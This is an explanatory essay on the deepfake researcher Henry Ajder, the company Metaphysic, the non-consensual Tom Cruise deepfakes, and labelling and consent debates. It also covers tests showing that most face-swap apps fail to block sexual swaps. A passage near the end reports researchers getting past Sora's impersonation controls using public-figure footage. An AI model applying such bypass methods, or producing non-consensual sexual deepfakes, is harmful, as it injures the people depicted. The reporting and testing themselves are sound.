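# Henry Ajder at Metaphysic and the ethics of commercial deepfake companies

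## Henry Ajder, Metaphysic and how face swapping works

Henry Ajder is a researcher and broadcaster who studies deepfakes, which are video, images or audio in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not. In 2019 he was the first author of an early count of deepfake videos online, nearly all of which were pornographic. In 2021 he became head of policy and partnerships at Metaphysic, a London company that used the same kind of technology for advertisements and film. Metaphysic had grown out of a series of viral TikTok videos that put Tom Cruise's face on another actor.

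Ajder had researched the harm that deepfakes do, and with this move he joined a business that made them. The move raises the question of what a commercial deepfake company owes to the people whose faces it recreates and to everyone else the technology affects. Most of Metaphysic's written statements on ethics came from its chief executive, Tom Graham, and his statements are not evidence of what Ajder thought.

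### How a model swaps one face for another

A face swap replaces a filmed performer's face with the AI-generated face of another person, called the subject. The performer does the acting, while the subject provides the likeness, meaning a recognisable face, voice or manner.

Face swapping usually relies on an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so training pushes the encoder to keep the features most useful for redrawing a face.

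For a swap, the developer trains one encoder, E, on pictures of both people but gives each person a separate decoder, P for the performer and S for the subject. Training adjusts all three until P(E(x)) looks like x for any picture x of the performer, and S(E(y)) looks like y for any picture y of the subject. The developer doesn't need pictures of the two people with the same expression, which would be very hard to find. Because both decoders share one encoder, its output tends to describe what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the angle of the head, the opening of the mouth and the direction of the light. Details specific to one person, like the shape of the nose, end up in that person's decoder.

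To swap the faces, the software encodes a frame x of the performer and decodes it with the subject's decoder instead of the performer's. The result, S(E(x)), is the subject's face with the performer's expression. The software repeats this for every frame and pastes each new face over the old one. Many systems also train a second network to tell generated faces from real photographs, and use its scores to train the decoder to produce more realistic pictures. This arrangement is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

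### Why a convincing swap still took skilled work in 2021

A face swap changes only the face. The hair, build, gestures and (unless someone clones it) voice remain the performer's, so a good result depends on a performer who can pass for the subject. Fortune (2021) attributed the popularity of the Cruise videos to both a "virtuoso impression" of the actor and highly polished special effects.

The model can smear the image when a hand passes in front of the face. A network that processes each frame without reference to the previous one produces flicker. Some of the performer's features may carry over into the generated face. Common models produced faces 256 pixels square, too coarse for a cinema close-up, although Disney had reached 1,024. Effects artists could hide many of these flaws by choosing shots and retouching frames, but this was slow.

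Chris Umé, the Belgian visual-effects specialist behind the Tom Cruise deepfake videos, spent two and a half months just training a model on pictures and footage of the actor, according to My Kiss Radio's *Tom Cruise Deepfake Creators Start A New AI Company* (2021), which relayed an interview with CNN. Free code was available, but IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported that the public software of 2019 required enough data, tweaking and time that it deterred most amateurs.

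Graham saw this difficulty as protection. He said in Bloomberg's *Winklevoss Twins, Logan Paul Back Metaverse Startup Metaphysic* that the technology behind really good deepfakes was, "luckily", "relatively hard to use". But a sexual deepfake does not need to be really good to do harm, and Graham conceded in the same interview that it was harder to control the harm done when someone in a small town makes one of an acquaintance and passes it round locally.

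Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reported that the volume of deepfakes online grew by roughly 900% a year from 2023 to 2025 and that AI images had become harder to tell from real ones. The article also described an Australian experiment in which some people, after training, identified AI-generated faces with near-perfect accuracy, so human judgement can still be useful. But Hany Farid, one of the best-known specialists in digital forensics, now doubts his own ability to spot fakes, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026).

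### Ajder's route to the subject, and the 2019 count

Ajder trained as a philosopher, with a first degree from Warwick and an MPhil from Cambridge, according to Cambridge Advance Online's *Henry Ajder*. In an interview for Jesus College, Cambridge (*Henry Ajder*), he said that his studies centred on AI ethics and perception, and that the first deepfakes, in 2017, convinced him that AI-generated media would change the world. He worked as an emerging-technologies researcher at Nesta, a London innovation think tank, and then led research at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed software for detecting deepfakes. Deeptrace was founded in 2018 and later renamed Sensity.

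Ajder became known for a study he wrote at Deeptrace with Giorgio Patrini, the company's founder and chief executive, and other colleagues. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) was an attempt to measure the deepfakes on the open web. In June and July 2019 the team searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake" and counted the results. They used Google and links from forums to find sites devoted to sexual deepfakes, which put a person into sexual material without consent. For other kinds of deepfake, they counted the videos on YouTube channels that published little else, ran keyword searches on three smaller video sites, and checked each video by hand.

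The total was 14,678 videos, up 84% from 7,964 in December 2018, about seven months earlier. Nine dedicated sites held 13,254 of them, and mainstream pornography sites held another 802. Together these made up 96% of the total, leaving about 620 videos of other kinds. The videos on the four dedicated sites that published viewing figures had drawn more than 134 million views.

To identify the subjects, the team extracted names from video titles on the five largest dedicated sites and matched them against Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things. Every subject they identified was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. A quarter were South Korean, mostly K-pop singers, although the search had covered the English-speaking internet. On YouTube, 61% of the subjects were men.

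The 96% figure has become the best-known number in the field, but the search behind it had gaps. A keyword search finds only videos labelled "deepfake", and on YouTube the team counted only specialist channels, so they would have missed political or comic deepfakes on ordinary channels. That probably raised the pornographic share. Two of the dedicated sites may also have held some videos made without AI, which the team chose to include. The search missed sexual deepfakes too. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that the team had largely skipped the dark web, and a search of public sites could not find images that people sent each other privately. The Wikidata step would also have missed most private individuals, who rarely have an entry, so the finding that nearly all the subjects were entertainers is weak evidence of how often ordinary women were targets. The main result still holds, because there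 would have to be more than twenty times as many other deepfakes as the team found to match the pornographic ones.

Among outside experts, Farid saw value in mapping the field but thought little in the study would surprise specialists. Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, who both worked on the problem at American universities, wanted a peer-reviewed, university-led effort to follow it. That was reasonable, because Deeptrace was developing a remedy for the problem it was measuring.

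In remarks carried by Tech Times (2019), Ajder said public debate had focused on politics and fraud, while sexual deepfakes were "a very real, very current phenomenon" already harming many women. The study's political cases seem to support him. Its two main examples were a video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, and a sex tape that allegedly showed a Malaysian minister. People dismissed both as deepfakes, but experts found no signs of manipulation in either, and the damage came from the suspicion that they were fake.

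After Reddit closed the forum where deepfakes began, developers kept improving the original face-swap code as open-source software, which anyone may download, use and change. In the study, Ajder and his colleagues found 20 forums and communities for people who make deepfakes. Thirteen of them had almost 96,000 members in total, though some people probably belonged to several. Businesses sold custom videos for as little as $2.99.

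Their main case study was DeepNude, an app released in June 2019 that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creators withdrew it within days, after a critical article brought a flood of visitors, and said the world was "not ready". Other people kept repackaging and distributing copies, and two new services offered what they said were improved versions. The authors concluded that the creators had lost control of the app as soon as they made it available to download.

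### Metaphysic, from launch to sale

Graham announced Metaphysic on 22 June 2021 in a post on the company's website. He was a former lawyer who had moved into internet research and then into building technology companies in San Francisco and London. According to Metaphysic (2021), the company grew out of a private online group that Umé, a co-founder, had joined in 2018. Its members shared techniques and held one another to informal ethical standards, which Graham hoped would grow into formal codes of conduct. He also acknowledged that Umé depended on tools built by a wider community of academics, developers and artists.

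Much of the post was about terminology. Graham, its only named author, preferred "synthetic media", a term for all content made wholly or partly by AI, and argued that people unfairly judged the whole field by its worst products. He defined malicious deepfakes as a small subset intended to deceive or to harm the people shown. This is consistent with the 2019 count, because Ajder and colleagues counted deepfake videos, while synthetic media also includes video-game scenery and invented avatars. Graham's reliance on intent is less convincing, because someone who makes a sexual deepfake for his own amusement may not wish to deceive or hurt anybody, but the woman in it still suffers.

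Metaphysic began with commissions, and in August 2021 it was making advertisements and restoring old film, according to *How a deepfake Tom Cruise on TikTok turned into a very real AI company* (Metz, 2021). Its larger plan was to build a platform where brands, celebrities and other creators could produce synthetic media without Umé's skills. If the platform worked, it would remove the difficulty that Graham had called lucky.

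In January 2022 the company raised $7.5 million. Section 32, the venture firm of Google Ventures' founder Bill Maris, led the round. Other backers included the Winklevoss twins' investment firm and the YouTube star Logan Paul. By then Graham was pitching Metaphysic as a supplier to the metaverse, the immersive virtual worlds in which technology companies were investing heavily. Bloomberg reported a plan to give ordinary users a "hyper-real synthetic likeness" in place of a cartoon avatar. Graham gave the example of a shopper using a likeness of their own face and body to try on a jacket in an online Gucci store.

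The company later became better known for film work, especially for making the actors in *Here* look younger, which Cartoon Brew highlighted in its headline *DNEG Acquires Metaphysic, Firm Responsible For AI De-Aging In 'Here'*. Brahma, an AI company created by the visual-effects group DNEG, bought Metaphysic in February 2025. Ropes & Gray (2025), the law firm that acted for Brahma, described the deal as a merger that left Brahma valued at $1.43 billion. Graham was to take over as Brahma's chief executive once the two businesses had combined, according to DNEG's *Brahma Announces the Acquisition of Metaphysic* (2025).

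Prabhu Narasimhan was chief executive by November 2025, when Brahma AI (2025) announced that the integration was complete. The announcement did not mention Graham. Metaphysic's technology is now used in two products, Atman for digital humans and Vaani for translating speech. The company also advertised delivering content through workflows certified under C2PA, a technical standard for provenance data, which is attached to a file and records how it was made and edited.

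On 23 September 2026, Prime Focus said that Brahma AI, which it backs, had raised $150 million at a $2 billion valuation. Business Standard's *Prime Focus-backed Brahma AI raises $150 million at $2 billion valuation* (2026) listed Warner Bros., the NBA and the Mayo Clinic among Brahma AI's clients, and Narasimhan promised interactive digital humans soon.

### Ajder's post at the company

Ajder belongs to the early part of this history. Two listings from autumn 2021, one by Advertising Week and the other Double Exposure's *Henry Ajder*, give his title as head of policy and partnerships. According to the Advertising Week listing, he was shaping Metaphysic's approach to developing "hyperreal synthetic media technologies ethically and responsibly". Conference biographies normally come from the speaker or the employer, so this one is best read as the company's description of the job. It doesn't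 specify how much authority Ajder had, such as whether he could stop a project.

The post may have been part-time. The Org's *Henry Ajder* dates his advisory firm to September 2020, before Metaphysic existed, and the 2021 listings describe him as also working with governments, companies and NGOs. While at Metaphysic, he also set up Synthetic Futures, a group concerned with the ethics of synthetic media.

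The latest listing that places Ajder in the job is Netlaw Media's *Demystifying Deepfakes* (2022), a recording of a talk at that year's London Law Expo, with a banner image from June. No source says when he left. Jesus College, Cambridge mentions the job without dates, and Cambridge Advance Online leaves Metaphysic out of his biography. It is therefore unclear whether he still worked at Metaphysic after mid-2022.

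## The Tom Cruise videos: consent and labelling

Between February and June 2021, Chris Umé and the actor Miles Fisher posted ten TikTok videos in which Tom Cruise appears to play golf, perform a coin trick and find bubblegum inside a lollipop. Cruise had not agreed to any of them. Metaphysic requires the subject's consent for commercial work, so its defence of the videos shows what limits it thought that requirement should have.

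### How Umé and Fisher made the videos

Fisher had lived with his resemblance to Tom Cruise for years. In *How I Became The Fake Tom Cruise* (Fisher, 2022), he recalled being introduced as "the Tom Cruise guy" as he waited to give a graduation speech at Harvard. In August 2019 he made a video in which he played Cruise announcing a mock run for president. Umé put a generated Cruise face over Fisher's and posted the result on his own YouTube channel. Kahn (2021) reports in *Deepfake master behind those viral Tom Cruise videos says the technology should be regulated* that Umé had tried to contact Fisher for permission but never heard back.

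A year later Fisher asked for help with a sequel, in which Cruise concedes the election. They released it in January 2021 with both their names in the credits. Fisher also wanted deepfake clips to promote his podcast. The two men filmed four, and three became the first TikTok videos.

Umé trained his model with free software on 13,000 images of Cruise, taken from almost every angle, and refined it on another 5,000 to 6,000. Each clip then took two to three days to generate and about 24 hours to retouch frame by frame. He corrected eyes that didn't align and hair that changed between frames. In parts of the golf video he left Fisher's own face uncovered, because the resemblance was close enough that viewers couldn't easily tell. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist, mistook a generated mouth for Fisher's real one.

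Fisher also made his acting quieter and more ordinary, because his earlier, broader impressions of Cruise, with a loud laugh and jutting arms, looked like overacting on a phone screen. He described the change in an essay quoted in Uproxx's *The Fake Tom Cruise Explained Why His Deep Fake Videos Freak Him Out, Too*. The quieter acting removed the exaggeration by which people usually recognise an impression. Fisher also had a rule against "cheap shots", which ruled out jokes about Cruise's private life, family or religion.

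### Labelling and the viewers' reaction

The videos appeared on an account called @deeptomcruise, which didn't identify its creator. People tried to guess who was behind it until Fortune traced the clips to Umé, who had quietly linked to them on his LinkedIn page. Graham later told Quartz that the footage was "clearly labeled". The account name was a label of sorts, since "deep" hints at "deepfake", but it helped only viewers who noticed the name and knew the word, and it was easy to miss once other people began sharing the clips.

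Fisher remembered 4 million views in less than two days and tens of thousands of comments, "virtually all of them convinced" that they were watching Cruise. By June the videos had more than 100 million views and about 150,000 comments. Graham wrote in Metaphysic's launch post that many commenters sent love to the man they took for Cruise, while an equal number explained that he was synthetic. Neither man described a systematic count, and both had an interest in stressing how realistic the videos were. Their accounts may also differ partly because press coverage in between had taught many viewers that the videos were synthetic. Even so, *The impact of deepfakes* (Farmer, 2021) reported in October that the singer Justin Bieber had just been fooled.

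Graham found the comments "heartening". In the same post he called the videos the first AI-generated footage that millions of people could not distinguish from reality. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the videos were clearly labelled, and far fewer people would have written to Cruise if the label had worked.

### The consent rule and its exception

Graham told Quartz that Metaphysic would take on commercial projects only with the consent of the person whose likeness it recreated. The rule was in place by August 2021, when Metz reported it. By then, the company's paid work included a Gillette campaign with a young version of the American football player Deion Sanders, and a campaign for the Belgian Football Association that recreated two dead managers of the national team. Metz did not report who had consented on the managers' behalf.

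Graham argued that actors can refuse to be in a film by not turning up, but that this no longer works once a company has enough pictures to recreate them, so they need another way to refuse. His long-term proposal was for people to own the data that describes their faces, record their permissions on a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to alter) and receive a small payment for each use. A company could use such a ledger to show that it had permission, but the ledger couldn't stop anyone from training a model on publicly available pictures, as Umé had done for his Cruise videos.

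By the logic of Graham's own example, Cruise had not turned up. Umé told Metz that he had offered to give Cruise's management control of the account and to remove the videos, and that the reply only confirmed receipt of his message. In Graham's version, the team approached Cruise's representatives many times, offered them ownership and input, and eventually learned that they had "no specific comment". The accounts differ slightly, but neither man claimed to have consent. The videos were also already online when Umé offered to remove them. Cruise had a chance to object, which is worth something to a film star with a staff but much less to a private person who might never learn that a video existed.

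The company defended itself by arguing for an exception for art, parody and satire. Graham made this argument in Metaphysic's *Ethics and Synthetic Media* (2021), posted the day after the launch announcement. He accepted that a deepfake made without consent could devastate its subject, but argued that a blanket ban on such videos would weaken the role of humour in "our ability to speak truth to power". He asked who counts as a public figure and who decides, but left both questions open.

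Most of the rest of the post was about photography. Critics had once feared that cheap cameras and altered pictures would destroy the public's sense of reality. Graham thought the damage was limited because people learned not to take images at face value and professions adopted norms. He gave the example of Brian Walski, a photographer whom the Los Angeles Times fired for altering images from the Iraq war without disclosing it. The comparison is useful on deception, where it supports plain disclosure, but it has little bearing on consent, because public scepticism does not give people control over their own faces.

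The exception is easiest to defend when the subject is powerful and the joke is about that power, as in a caricature of a dictator, which no one would expect him to license. The Cruise videos are a different kind of comedy. Graham called them "parody" in the launch post, but he later told Quartz that he didn't think they were political parody, though he maintained that society should leave room for such things. His position is reasonable, since comedians have long impersonated film stars without asking. But it rests on a freedom to entertain, which is a weaker reason to override a person's wishes than holding the powerful to account, especially when the entertainment helps to sell something.

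The videos first publicised a podcast and soon a company, Metaphysic, although Fisher and Umé had not monetised the TikTok account, according to TODAY. The trade press used the clips to introduce Metaphysic to advertisers, as in *Deepfake Tom Cruise creator launches production house creating hyperreal content* (Douglas, 2021). A later clip, filmed at Harvard, credited its soundtrack to Metaphysic.ai, and in July 2022 the company put the opening of Fisher's essay on its website.

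Under Metaphysic's rule, a brand that hired the company to make ten Cruise videos would have needed Cruise's permission. Metaphysic got much the same benefit without his permission, because no client had paid for the clips. It could have closed this loophole by counting any video it used for self-promotion as commercial. Fisher seems to have seen the limits of the arrangement. He told TODAY that with Cruise's consent they could move beyond "small parody clips" and everyone would get paid.

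Graham wrote both June posts and spoke to Quartz for the company. The exception is therefore Metaphysic's stated position, and attributing it to Ajder would be a mistake.

### Defining malice by intent

Metaphysic's second defence was to define malicious deepfakes by intent, and by that definition the Cruise videos are not malicious. Umé told Kahn that he wanted to "make people smile and make people wonder" and did not want to fool anyone, and nothing in the clips suggests otherwise.

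The intent behind a deepfake does matter. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, published in Tech Policy Press, analysed Purdue University's database of political deepfakes, focusing on the 2024 US presidential election, and found that most were not intended to mislead. Some were absurd jokes about politicians, while others promoted causes, taught viewers about deepfakes or flattered a candidate. A rule that treated every unauthorised political deepfake as malicious would apply to all of these.

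A person can foresee a deception without wanting it. By early March 2021 Umé was already answering journalists' questions about the danger of people being fooled, and he and Fisher posted most of the ten videos after the first three had caused confusion. Umé told CBS News' *Synthetic Media* that they believed they were doing nothing to harm Cruise's image "as long as we're making clear this is a parody". He may well be right about Cruise, but his defence leaves out the viewers. A standard based on foreseeable effects would have called for a plainer label from the fourth video onwards, whatever the two men intended.

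Intent is also hard for others to check. Someone who has made something cruel or misleading can say afterwards that it was only a joke. A report that Ajder co-wrote while at Metaphysic takes its title from this excuse.

### "Just Joking!" and the labelling dilemma

In December 2021, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, and the Co-Creation Studio at MIT's Open Documentary Lab published *Just Joking! Deepfakes, Satire and the Politics of Synthetic Media*. Ajder wrote it with Joshua Glick, a film scholar at Hendrix College, and WITNESS's *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released* credits Ajder with the lead research. The report is the fullest written account of consent and labelling from his time at Metaphysic, though he shared the authorship and wrote it for organisations with their own priorities.

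*¡Es broma! Deepfakes, sátira y las políticas de los medios artificiales* (2021) is the Spanish executive summary of a WITNESS and MIT Open Documentary Lab report on more than 70 cases. In some, artists mocked authoritarian leaders or recreated victims of injustice to demand action. In others, people used comedy to attack marginalised groups and then defended the attacks as jokes. The summary offers questions about consent instead of rules: whether a satirist ever needs consent from someone in power, whether anyone can meaningfully consent to a third party using their image however it likes, and when it is acceptable to recreate the dead.

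Another of its questions, which goes further than Graham's posts did, is whether the photographic realism of deepfakes means they should require consent when other forms of parody do not. This question is central to the Cruise videos. If Fisher had performed the same sketches with his own face, most people would have called them impressions and not thought about consent. The generated face led viewers to attribute the performance to Cruise.

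The authors treat labelling as a dilemma. In a published excerpt, *Deepfake Tools of the Trade* (Ajder and Glick, 2021), they note that a newspaper or broadcaster can frame a parody with a caption or a presenter's remark, while a clip on social media often reaches people with no context at all. A watermark or an opening warning may take the force out of the satire. If the marker is faint or missing, viewers and platform moderators may misread the clip. Artists had resolved this in different ways:

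| Work | What the makers synthesised | How they labelled it |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Reckonings*, by Stephanie Lepp | Men such as the US judge Brett Kavanaugh and the broadcaster Alex Jones, confronting their own conduct | Watermarks, with disclaimers at the start and end |
| *Spectre*, by Bill Posters and Daniel Howe | Celebrities and technology executives, boasting of how they manipulate users through their data | A website that presents it as art, but no text before the videos |
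| *Roadrunner*, directed by Morgan Neville | The voice of the late chef Anthony Bourdain, reading a despairing email he had written to a friend | None in the film |

Lepp believed that her labels added to the effect, because viewers could know that a confession was fake and still find it moving. Posters thought that introductory text would weaken his videos, and he wanted platforms to face the problem of classifying them. Each position makes sense for the artist's work. Lepp's videos depict these men showing remorse, and viewers can consider what that would be like without being fooled. *Spectre* relies more on a moment of uncertainty.

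*Roadrunner* is a documentary, so its audience had more reason to assume the voice was real. Neville also said he had consent through Bourdain's literary executor and his widow, Ottavia Busia, but Busia publicly denied it. A label would have addressed the deception but not the dispute over consent.

Ajder and Glick conclude that no single kind of label suits every work. Their other examples suggest that labels can differ in more than how noticeable they are. In *Welcome to Chechnya*, a documentary about persecuted gay and transgender people, the film-makers replaced the faces of 23 people to protect them and left a slight halo around each head. The halo remains when a clip is shared elsewhere, but viewers have to know what it means. *In Event of Moon Disaster*, an installation with a deepfaked Richard Nixon, includes a "reveal" of how its makers produced the illusion. Umé could have ended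 each Cruise clip with a similar reveal, which would have kept the surprise but corrected the false impression for viewers who watched to the end.

In the excerpt's three sentences on the Cruise videos, Ajder and Glick describe them as strikingly realistic, say that Umé and Fisher did not intend them to deceive, point out the account name, and add that the videos tricked "some viewers" once they circulated more widely. The last point is accurate but mild, given that Graham himself had written of millions. The passage doesn't mention that Cruise had not consented, though the next paragraph covers objections by the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the rapper Jay-Z to synthetic versions of their voices.

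The excerpt also does not mention that Umé had co-founded the company where Ajder worked. It calls Umé an "expert VFX designer". The executive summary does not mention the connection either, and WITNESS's announcement introduces Ajder as a deepfake expert. His job was no secret, because the film festival Double Exposure gave his Metaphysic title in his biography for a preview of the report that autumn. It is unconfirmed whether the full report discloses the connection. Without a one-line disclosure, someone reading only the excerpt could not have known that one of its authors was assessing his own employer's best-known work.

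Katerina Cizek, who produced the report for the Co-Creation Studio, has since returned to the subject with shirin anlen in *How Sora 2 Mainstreams the Collapse Between Irony and Information*. They recall that "Just Joking!" warned against automated moderation that removes satire because it can't recognise a joke. They now see a larger threat in Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released in September 2025, which could produce realistic 25-second scenes. In 2021 Umé had reassured people that nobody could sit at home and "just click on a button" to match his work (Michigan Public, 2021), but that was no longer true four years later.

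Satire, anlen and Cizek argue, needs an audience that already knows what is real, and a flood of convincing video removes this shared knowledge. They describe a genuine video of someone in a Pikachu costume running from Turkish riot police, which went viral in March 2025 and was immediately followed by AI-made versions. But people quickly identified those fakes, so the example is better evidence that imitations appear fast than that the public can no longer tell what is real. Among other remedies, they want provenance data that stays with a file as it moves between platforms, and protections for likeness that allow for more than a yes or a no.

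### Consent in later film work

The consent rule was easier to follow in cinema. Metaphysic partnered with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and worked with the studio Miramax on *Here*, according to CoinDesk's *Company Linked to Tom Cruise Deepfake Addresses Ethical Questions Around the Technology*. Tom Hanks and Robin Wright, the de-aged leads of that 2024 film, each provided both the performance and the likeness, so they could refuse in the way Graham had described, by not turning up.

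Cartoon Brew reported that the same tools animated Rook, an android in *Alien: Romulus* (2024). Rook has the face of Ian Holm, who played a similar android in the first *Alien* film. Holm died in 2020 and so could not consent himself, but the director, Fede Álvarez, said that Holm's estate had agreed. That satisfies the company's rule only if an estate can consent in place of the subject, which Graham did not address in his statements to Quartz and Metz.

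Graham had suggested a stronger arrangement to CBS News in 2021, in which well-known actors could have their data collected while alive so that they could appear in films after their deaths. The actor would then make the decision and could set limits. An estate has to judge what the actor would have wanted, and its members may have a financial interest in the answer. It can even be unclear whether the family agreed, as Busia's denial showed in the case of *Roadrunner*.

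## Face-swap apps and the Synthetic Futures group: rules for deployment

A film company knows whose face it is about to recreate, so it can ask the actor or estate for permission. The maker of a face-swap app usually doesn't know whose faces its users supply, and the people in the pictures may never find out that their faces were used.

In March 2021, three months before Metaphysic launched, Ajder and the writer Nina Schick published *Deepfake apps are here and we can't let them run amok* in WIRED. Realistic deepfakes still took money and skill. The creators of *South Park* had employed 20 specialists on a satirical deepfake show and said its first 15-minute video cost millions. But apps already offered rougher face swaps to anyone with a phone. One app, Reface, had more than 20 million downloads by August 2020, and its chief executive was planning full-body swaps.

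Schick and Ajder wrote that the spread of advanced deepfake apps as everyday products raised questions about potential misuse. They cited a Telegram bot that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. More than 100,000 such images, some of minors, had circulated on Telegram channels.

### Who chooses the face and the scene

In December 2021 Ajder, by then at Metaphysic, told Reuters about three safeguards used by face-swap apps, in a report carried by The Japan Times (2021). Some apps let users put faces only into scenes the developer had selected. Some required the person whose face was being used to verify their identity, and some used AI to detect pornographic uploads. Ajder added that these measures were not always effective.

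Limiting users to pre-selected scenes is the simplest of these safeguards, because it stops them from uploading a pornographic video and putting someone's face into it. But it works only if the developer chooses harmless scenes. In 2021 Ajder found a website that offered a library of pornographic videos. *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos* (Hao, 2021) described the site without naming it. A user uploaded one photograph of a face, picked a video and saw a preview within seconds, then paid to download the full version. The site presented itself as a responsible way to explore fantasies and encouraged people to use their own faces, but nothing stopped them from using someone else's, and comments on forums suggested that they were already doing so.

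Ajder tried to get the site's hosting service to take it offline. The site closed to new users in August, after Hao tried three times to reach its creator, and according to Jezebel it disappeared the day after her article came out. By then another site was attempting the same thing. Limiting users to fixed scenes does not prevent abuse by itself. This site gave users less choice than many harmless apps do, but its developer had picked the scenes for abuse.

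FaceMagic, an app with more than a million downloads, let users put a face into any scene. It promised harmless fun with friends and celebrities in app stores, but advertised "deepfake porn in a sec" on pornography sites. For Vice's *A Popular Face Swap App Is Advertising Deepfakes on Porn Sites*, reporters paid the $10 monthly fee, uploaded a photograph and a pornographic video, and had a sexual deepfake within seconds. When they tried the same with Reface, the app refused to process the video and warned them about inappropriate content. A filter can therefore prevent some abuse even when an app accepts uploaded videos, although one blocked video is weak evidence of how well Reface's filter worked overall.

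Reuters described an unnamed app with the same store description and advertising slogan. The advertising network ExoClick suspended the app's ads after Reuters got in touch. Google removed the app's page for about two weeks, then restored it with a rating for teenagers instead of everyone. The new rating might protect young users, but not the women whose pictures other people uploaded. Ajder told Reuters there was a "big difference" between an app explicitly marketed as a pornographic tool and one that was not. This app was marketed both ways, so anyone who judged it by its store page would have misclassified it.

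### How the apps performed in 2026

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) ran a much larger test in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. They searched the Apple and Google app stores for "face swap", collected 420 apps and found 155 that worked and let the user upload both the face and the body. In each of these apps, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body. They used four pairs of AI-generated pictures, showing a man and a woman with lighter skin and a man and a woman with darker skin.

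In 109 of the 155 apps, or 70%, all four swaps succeeded. Another 16 apps blocked some of the swaps, and 30 blocked them all. Reface was one of the 16, because it failed to block the swap for the man with darker skin. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit material but made the swap anyway. More popular apps were no safer than others.

Another 50 apps supplied the scenes and let users upload only a face. None had nude scenes, though 22 had sexually suggestive ones, such as women in bikinis. This is good evidence that apps with fixed scenes are harder to misuse than apps that accept any upload, although all these apps, unlike the website Ajder found, came from stores that review what they sell. Testing each app with four pictures is also a better way to find out whether it has a filter than to find out how reliable the filter is.

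The failure rate was 80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain the gap, since Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple has no equivalent rule. This fits what Ajder recommended in an October 2021 interview with the European Science-Media Hub. He opposed a ban on all technology that could produce deepfakes, because most of it had legitimate uses. He wanted app stores and other platforms to remove malicious tools, and internet providers to block known services, so that abusers would meet as much "friction" as possible. He accepted that determined people would still find the tools.

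The stores have since acted against the most obvious cases. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reported that by June some apps for making fake nudes no longer appeared in either store's results for search terms that had previously found them. That method works less well on ordinary face-swap apps, because none of the 155 that Daffalla and colleagues tested mentioned nudity in its store description. A reviewer has to try the app to find out what it allows.

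### Checking whose face it is

Many apps leave it to the user to make sure that the people shown in a clip agreed to appear in it, which a nudity filter does not check. ThePrint described an Indian app that turns two photographs into a video of the two people kissing. An on-screen notice tells users to upload only pictures of themselves or of people who have given permission, and the finished clip carries the app's watermark. The watermark may show viewers that the kiss is fake, but the notice relies on users' honesty, and a user without permission has a reason to ignore it.

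In autumn 2021 Jezebel asked Ajder whether a company could offer deepfake pornography made with consent. He said it was possible in principle, but very hard without "a very bespoke service" involving signed contracts, passports and video calls. He also asked whether the performer whose body appears in the video would have to agree, which most discussions of likeness leave out. Jezebel introduced him as a researcher and did not mention Metaphysic, so the answer seems to be his own view. Still, it illustrates the difference between Metaphysic's two lines of business. Commissioned work for a known actor can include contracts and calls, but these would be slow and expensive on the platform the company planned for ordinary creators.

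Automated identity checks are cheaper, and people can fool them. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had controls meant to stop users from impersonating others. TIME reported that researchers at Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, got past these controls with every public figure they tried, using footage from earnings calls and interviews. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system to do this and that the company was strengthening Sora's protections. Reality Defender's chief executive said "any smart 10th grader" could find the necessary tools.

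### Synthetic Futures

Jesus College, Cambridge records that Ajder set up Synthetic Futures while he was Metaphysic's head of policy. The company sponsored the group. Reface's *Synthetic Futures Launches to Promote Positive Uses of Synthetic Media* lists the video-presenter company Synthesia, the voice-cloning company Respeecher and the lip-syncing app Wombo among the group's members. Chris Umé joined as an individual artist, and Reface joined in September 2021. The group described itself as an open community for companies, artists, researchers and policymakers. Its stated purpose was to share ideas about the good and bad effects of synthetic media, and it planned to operate through online discussion, "action groups" and virtual events.

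The first live event took place in October 2021. Reface's *You will be able to produce the Avengers on your smartphone* summarises a panel there with the heads of Reface, Wombo and Uberduck, a synthetic-speech company. The panel was meant to cover how their products prevented misuse, among other things, but most of the summary is about why the apps went viral and what they offer creators. On misuse, the three men talked mainly about transparency. The head of Wombo compared provenance data to the list of ingredients on a cereal box, and the head of Uberduck wanted an open standard that would let anyone verify content. Reface's own policy adviser chaired the discussion.

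Companies had a reasonable case for beginning this way. Apple told Reuters in 2021 that it had no specific rules for deepfake apps, legislation was patchy, and the developers knew their tools better than lawmakers did. D-ID, which animates photographs of faces, wrote an ethics pledge that it hoped would lead to wider industry guidelines. In *How We Got To Our Ethics Pledge*, first published by Synthetic Futures, the company said the work had forced it to set up procedures it might not otherwise have considered.

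In the same article, D-ID acknowledged that a start-up is under great pressure to grow fast and that it "feels unnatural" to put any obstacle in the way of growth. D-ID's best-known product at the time animated family photographs of the dead, who could not consent. The company decided that the benefit to their relatives mattered more than the lack of consent. Many people would agree, but the company also profited from the product it was judging.

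The weakness of the arrangement was that members set their own rules and judged whether they had kept them. None of the accounts by Reface, D-ID and Metaphysic mentions a shared standard, a check on members or a penalty. A developer that profited from abuse, as FaceMagic's did, had no reason to join. On this evidence, Synthetic Futures was a forum for discussion. Ajder's biography in The Creative Process' *How is AI Changing Our Perception of Reality, Creativity & Human Connection?* says that he "previously" led the group and that it brought together more than 50 organisations. It is unclear whether or when the group formally closed.

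Ajder also spoke for Metaphysic about synthetic media to audiences outside the industry. He addressed security professionals in a podcast, Mattingly's *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media Ethics Explained* (2021), and lawyers in the 2022 talk that Netlaw Media recorded.

### Metaphysic's own limits

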